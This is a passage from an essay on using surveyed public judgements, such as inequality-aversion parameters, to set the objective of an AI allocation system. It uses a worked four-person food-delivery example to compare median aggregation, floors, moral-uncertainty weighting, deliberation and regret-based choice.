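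Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows a little manipulation in return for better results. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of reward weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable. The algorithm calculates an MLE with a margin of error for each labeler. It then considers every coordinate-by-coordinate median these margins allow, scores each possible model by the median least favourable to it, and picks the highest-scoring model. What a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons they make, provided the comparisons cover the range of things the model might do.

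The guarantee relies on conditions that an allocating system may not meet. It assumes the designer can set the average level of each feature independently. When the features are what the poorest, middle and richest recipients get, a limited supply makes that impossible, because more for one means less for another. The proof that the method approaches the best average also assumes that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their mean. That is reasonable when opinions are spread symmetrically, but estimates of inequality aversion are typically skewed. Part of the shortfall also grows with the number of labelers, so if the panel doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

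*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) raises a different objection. Even if every worker is honest, the median doesn't give full weight to the most accurate one, and the resulting loss persists however long the process runs. This fault is serious when workers judge something with a right answer, such as whether a summary is faithful. It matters less for inequality weights, because no one has a record of accuracy that would identify the best judge of ε.

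The median seems to work well for predicting survey answers. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trained models on labels made from groups of answers to questions like those in the World Values Survey, with privacy protection for the respondents. Median labels gave errors as low as or lower than mean labels, and labels based on the most common answer did much worse. This supports the median as a summary of what people say, but it can't show whether a system should act on that summary.

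### Protecting the minority

Fixed ballots are one way to give a large minority some influence without rewarding exaggeration. In the blend of the average and the lowest amount, suppose 100 respondents want s = 0 and 99 want s = 1. The median is 0, and the system chooses X. If the designer adds 198 fixed ballots spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the median of all 397 is 99/199, or about 0.5. The worst-off now get almost half the weight, in line with the share of respondents who wanted them to have all of it, and the system chooses Y. Freeman and colleagues prove that, for two alternatives, even spacing is the only arrangement that both resists manipulation and splits the weight proportionally when each voter wants all of it on one alternative. However, even spacing depends on the scale, so the result would change if the designer spaced the ballots evenly in some other measure of aversion.

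Another reply is to stop looking for one parameter and hold a vote on each decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind resists manipulation when each person only says which of two options they prefer, because there is nothing to exaggerate. It would choose B over A, as Eva and Grace wish. But pairwise votes can still go in circles, so they don't settle which option to deliver if (2, 10, 19), (5, 5, 15) and (4, 10, 10) are all available at once. A persistent minority also still loses each vote.

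They also show that a single deployed model can reproduce the average effect of letting a randomly chosen respondent decide, the rule that Kim and colleagues' work led to. Under that rule, a 49 per cent minority would get its way about 49 per cent of the time, but under the median it never would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize a total subject to floors that limit harm, and a developer could combine the same floors with a median. The floors can apply to groups as well as to individuals, so a developer could use the median ε to choose only among allocations that no group of respondents finds much worse than a default. As with the kidney data, this protects the people who gave their opinions but may not protect recipients such as Ana. A floor on what she receives protects her directly. If nobody may have less than 2 units, the system rejects X and chooses Y, whatever the median respondent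 thinks.

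## Whether public judgement should set the objective

A designer needs a reason either to override the median respondent and give Ana 2 units or to follow the median respondent and leave her with 1. The estimates don't provide that reason, because a figure such as ε = 0.48 only summarizes people's answers. Anyone who wants an AI system to act on such a figure has to explain why those answers should have authority over what Ana gets.

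### Three grounds of authority

One reason to use the public's answers is that they are evidence about what is right, much as many people's guesses at the weight of an ox are evidence of its weight. A democratic reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and programmers have no claim to a bigger say than anyone else. A more modest reason is that the answers show what the public will accept, which a developer needs to know even if the public is mistaken.

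The choice between them affects how a researcher should run the survey.

| | Evidence about what is right | Democratic legitimacy | What people will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | People likely to judge well, from varied backgrounds | Everyone affected, or a random sample of them | Whoever can use, fund or block the system |
| Information beforehand | As much as helps them judge | The same offer to all, with no test | Only what the public will have |
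| Confused answers | Discard them | Keep them | Keep them, since confused people also complain |

Suppose 100 people compare the distributions X = (1, 2, 5, 6) and Y = (2, 2, 3, 4), and 40 of them misunderstand the question. Of the 60 who understand it, 33 prefer Y. Of the other 40, 28 choose X, perhaps because it comes first on the page. A designer who wants evidence about which distribution is better drops the 40 and chooses Y, by 33 to 27. A designer who wants legitimacy counts everybody and chooses X, by 55 to 45. A designer who wants acceptance learns that most people will object to Y at first, and that a better explanation might win some of them over.

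Researchers don't always select responses in a way that fits their reason for consulting the public. Layard and Oparina defend their estimate by appealing to the median voter, so they were right to keep people who said the question made no sense. Dropping the ratings of zero is harder to justify on that basis, because a zero may be the sincere view of someone who sees no value in making happy people happier. Robson, Harlass and Brück kept fewer than half of their Dutch respondents. This makes sense if the answers are evidence, but if they are treated as votes, excluding more than half of the respondents leaves the result with little legitimacy.

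The evidence view has a mathematical basis in a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each is right only 45 per cent of the time. Asking more people therefore helps only if they are, on the whole, right more often than wrong. It doesn't correct an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by the wording of the question.

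A survey gives an objective less legitimacy than a vote would, because respondents usually don't know that their answers will set the objective, nobody campaigns for the alternatives beforehand, and respondents can't reverse the result later. General attitudes to inequality are also a poor guide to whether people will accept a particular objective. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that people who learn about rising inequality may want less of it without becoming much more supportive of redistributive policies. A developer who wants to know whether people will accept an objective should ask them about that objective.

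### A majority can be wrong

Schokkaert and Tarroux grant that a view of justice doesn't become acceptable because most people hold it. They still think people's judgements can be used in moral reasoning through what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a thinker adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Theorists usually rely on their own judgements of the cases, but Schokkaert and Tarroux want to include other people's too, because the intuitions of a white, highly educated male professor with an income in the top tenth may be badly biased.

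They give the transfer principle as an example. Respondents reject it most often when the transfer isolates the poorest person, as Cleo's gift to Ben isolates Ana. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that these respondents imagine Ana's life getting worse as the gap above her widens, even though she still has 1 unit. If the gap does have this effect for the good in question, the theorist can include the effect when measuring Ana's wellbeing. If it doesn't, the theorist can keep the principle and explain why. In either case, the reason behind the answers matters, not the number of people who gave them.

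This use of the data doesn't justify putting the median answer straight into an objective. Schokkaert and Tarroux call it premature to let the results guide tax analysis directly, and say that nobody has yet established when the average or median answer leads to good outcomes.

The philosopher Greg Bognar is more sceptical. His *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* (2012) responds to an argument against prioritarianism by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who start from surveys about health care. In their example, one person is equally likely to develop a slight or a very severe impairment, and must choose in advance between a drug that would cure the slight one and a drug that would ease the severe one somewhat. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it reasonable to be indifferent if the two gains are equally large for that person. But if some people will have the slight impairment and others the severe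 one, they think we should favour those with the severe one. They argue that prioritarianism can't explain this difference, because it gives extra weight to gains for the badly off in both cases.

Bognar doubts that the survey findings support this argument, and also discusses the wider use of "empirical ethics" in ethical theory. The argument needs several assumptions beyond the survey findings, such as that everybody in the same state of health is equally well off, and that people's attitude to health risks is constant. Bognar also notes that patients who have adapted to a chronic condition tend to rate it as less bad than people without it do. Even if the findings hold, they may not show which theory is right. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defence* accepts that the two cases differ, but attributes this to respect for a person's autonomy when only their own life is at stake, which prioritarians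 can value too.

The same problem arises for ε, because a researcher needs a welfare function and a scale to turn a choice into a parameter. It also affects philosophers who ignore surveys. Kahane (2013) argues that a philosopher who builds a theory on intuitions about cases is already making psychological assumptions. If our moral intuitions are reliable, psychological evidence about them should count when we justify moral principles. Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, discuss a field that studies what prompts people's moral judgements and how they reach them. Such studies can help to sort the answers, since a preference that survives rewording the question and reordering the options is better evidence than one that disappears.

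### Decisions that come before the survey

Some developers may turn to public opinion to avoid making ethical choices themselves. Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that they can't avoid these choices, because a designer must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The system can't settle these questions itself, because its answers would depend on how the designer set up the process. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it.

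Standing, meaning whose views count, can by itself settle the choice between X and Y. If the four recipients vote and each wants the larger share, X wins by two votes to one, because Ben gets 2 either way and has no preference. If the designer asks outsiders, the result depends on their ε. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may prefer speed, while everyone else bears the pollution, and one study found that driving style changes a car's energy use per mile by 13 per cent. Baum also points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and that future generations can't answer surveys. Measurement is also difficult, since 41 studies of how much people discount future gains produced annual rates from −6 per cent to infinity, an even wider spread than the one for ε.

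In *What Is the General Welfare?*, the economist Charles Manski identifies a related regress. If people disagree about the welfare function, economists who ask them which one they prefer will get conflicting answers. Combining those answers requires a second welfare function, which the public can't have chosen.

Baum concludes that consulting the public at most reduces how far designers impose their own views, and that the choice of whose views count can matter more than whether to consult at all. Even so, that reduction is useful. A developer who sets ε directly can pick the value that gives the deliveries they want, but would find the result much harder to predict if they had to announce the question, sample, exclusions and averaging method before seeing any answers. The announcement also lets critics object to specific choices, such as a sample with no one who lives as far from the depot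 as Ana.

Using the median protects a survey against respondents who exaggerate, but not against outsiders who persuade respondents to change their views. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to change society's values in order to change what an AI system does.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject aggregated preferences as the target for AI. They cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and a survey in which 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. They argue that a system that copied such attitudes would help perpetuate them. The bribery figure is weak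 evidence of bad values, since people can agree that bribery works and still hate it. The support for physical punishment is a clear example of a widespread view that few AI companies would want to build into their systems.

One proposal is that developers train AI systems to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's differing values shape the systems' behaviour only within those limits. Each of these aims can be judged by a standard other than public opinion. For example, a forecast is accurate if it matches what happens.

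The choice between X and Y has no such standard. Kazeev and Phan identify a broad category of legitimate trade-offs, where no external test makes one side right and both sides respect the limits. The weight on Ana's extra unit seems to belong there. For these trade-offs, they advise adapting to the people concerned or presenting the range of reasonable views. Neither is enough for a delivery system, which has to decide where to send the food.

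Their limits still help in judging a survey. If most respondents choose X because they wrongly believe that Ana gets a second parcel from someone else, accuracy requires the researcher to correct the belief and ask again. If a majority wants Dan to come first because he is related to the depot's manager, lawfulness may rule that out.

Kazeev and Phan answer the democratic objection by separating the legitimacy of a process from the quality of its results, since majorities have endorsed discrimination. They are right, but we still need to ask people. Kazeev and Phan describe their own limits as what humans, on reflection, want from AI, which is a claim about people's considered judgement. An impartial respondent who thinks carefully about X and Y comes closer to expressing an aspiration than a user who clicks on the more flattering of two replies.

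### The danger of experts choosing alone

If the public doesn't choose the welfare function, an expert usually does. In the theory of income tax, for example, researchers have usually chosen how strongly the function favours the poor. Manski warns that some economists pick a function because it justifies a policy they already support, and then present the choice as a practical one. He argues that economists should instead build these functions from people's actual, varied preferences, including their preferences about distribution.

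In climate economics, policy advice can depend heavily on the discount rate an expert chooses. In 2007 Nicholas Stern used a low rate and concluded that the world should cut emissions quickly and deeply, while William Nordhaus used a higher rate and concluded that it should act slowly and moderately. Economists choose such rates without asking the public how much future people should count.

A company has stronger motives than an economist to choose an ε that suits it. Suppose a delivery firm tells its investors how many units it delivers. Its managers will find it easy to believe that an ε of 0.5 is sensible, because it leads to X, with a total of 14 units. Elicited weights would at least give outsiders a figure to compare with the managers' choice.

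England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence sets a large-scale precedent for using such figures. It uses average preferences between states of health, estimated from surveys, when it recommends which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. Manski calls this a remarkable instance of a real planner using measured preferences. But the figures only measure how bad a condition is. They don't measure how much more a gain should count for a worse-off patient, so the precedent supports using surveyed preferences in policy without supporting any particular value of ε.

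The weakness of basing the objective on people's actual preferences is that some of those preferences are morally objectionable. Manski accepts that people may want to increase some inequalities or discriminate against certain groups. In one remedy Manski mentions, the economist Clifford Hildreth suggested in 1953 that planners could first remove ethically unacceptable options and then use people's preferences only to rank the rest.

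### Alternatives to one elicited number

A developer who doubts that a single survey figure should set the objective could, for example, weigh moral theories instead of respondents. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from moral aggregation, which combines different values or allows for uncertainty. A developer who is unsure which theory is right could score each allocation under every theory and weight each score by their confidence in that theory.

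Suppose the designer is 70 per cent confident in the utilitarian view and 30 per cent confident in maximin. With equally distributed equivalents, X scores 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.75, and Y scores 0.7 × 2.75 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.53. X stays ahead until confidence in maximin passes 43 per cent. If the option each theory ranks higher instead scores 1 and the other scores 0, the threshold is 50 per cent. The result therefore depends on the scale, as it did when we averaged respondents' scores. The method also returns the decision to the person whose confidence levels are used, in practice likely the developer, so it is better suited to guiding one person's thinking than to giving a decision authority.

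A floor below which nobody may fall is easier to explain to the public. Unlike the floor of 2 units that selects Y, a floor of 1 allows both allocations, so the choice depends on ε. For food, a nutritionist can help to set the floor, but no expert can do the same for ε. However, a floor applies however much others lose. Suppose the alternative to Y were (1.9, 2, 5, 6), with Ana getting 1.9 units. A floor of 2 would still require Y, which takes 4 units from Cleo and Dan to give Ana a tenth of a unit. Under Atkinson's function, only a judge with an ε of about 5 or more would prefer Y. A floor of 2.5 rules out both X and Y, so the designer also needs a rule for when there isn't enough for everyone to reach the floor. Floors work best at a level where falling short does serious harm, with some other rule above it.

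Different institutions could also use different functions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. A food bank exists to prevent hunger, so its donors, staff and users might well agree on Y. If the same four people are customers of a wholesaler and have paid for 1, 2, 5 and 6 units, the wholesaler should deliver X. A person can therefore favour Y in one setting and X in the other without being inconsistent, even though no single ε can account for both choices.

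Somebody still has to decide what role a system has, which can be unclear when, for example, a supermarket runs charity deliveries. Negotiation also risks giving people with more bargaining power the standard they want. Kazeev and Phan add that if the parties hold bad values, their agreement may endorse those values.

Under informed deliberation, the public still decides, but only after thinking the question through. *Health inequality aversion, e-learning interventions, and personality tests* adapted online teaching by Cookson and colleagues and found that it changed how averse to inequality participants were. For X and Y, the teaching might explain that Cleo and Dan lose 4 units between them so that Ana can have one more, and that 1 unit may or may not be enough for her to live on. Some people will change their choice after hearing this, and their second choice is the better evidence.

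It is less clear whether people should then discuss the question together. Seth Baum warns of groupthink and of favouritism towards one's own group, and notes that individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. A researcher can record people's views privately before and after the discussion to detect any shift towards the loudest speaker's view. Deliberation also makes participants less representative of the public. After two days of discussion, a panel may choose Y for good reasons while most of the town still prefers X. This is a gain on the evidence view, but a problem for anyone who needs the town to accept the result.

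The last option is to report what the system would do across a range of ε and leave the choice open. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of policies that includes, for every power mean from the plain average to maximin, at least one policy that achieves a chosen share of the highest possible welfare. In an example about helping members of a health programme on a limited budget, they set the share at 60 per cent and needed three policies. Staff could see what each policy did for people of different ages and levels of education.

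Y alone meets a 60 per cent standard. It does worst relative to X when ε is 0, where its 2.75 is still 79 per cent of X's 3.50, while X falls to half of Y's value under maximin. So a designer who wants to avoid being badly wrong has some reason to pick Y, even without knowing anybody's ε. An 80 per cent standard requires a set with both X and Y.

Manski's work on planning under uncertainty uses a similar idea called maximum regret, the most by which a choice could fall short of the best option. If ε may be anywhere between 0.5 and 3, X could fall short by up to 0.69 units of equally distributed equivalent per person and Y by up to 0.46, so Y is the safer choice. If the range is 0.5 to 1.5, the figures are 0.14 for X and 0.46 for Y, so X is safer. The choice therefore depends heavily on the ends of the range. Surveys are a reasonable way to set them, since ruling out extreme values takes much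 less precision than finding the right one.

The designer doesn't have to apply a rule like this. If a town council pays for the deliveries, the designer can tell the councillors that the system will choose X if ε is below 1.25 and Y if ε is above 1.25, what each choice would mean for the four recipients, and how residents answered when somebody explained the question to them. The councillors can then vote on the choice, and residents who dislike the result can vote them out.
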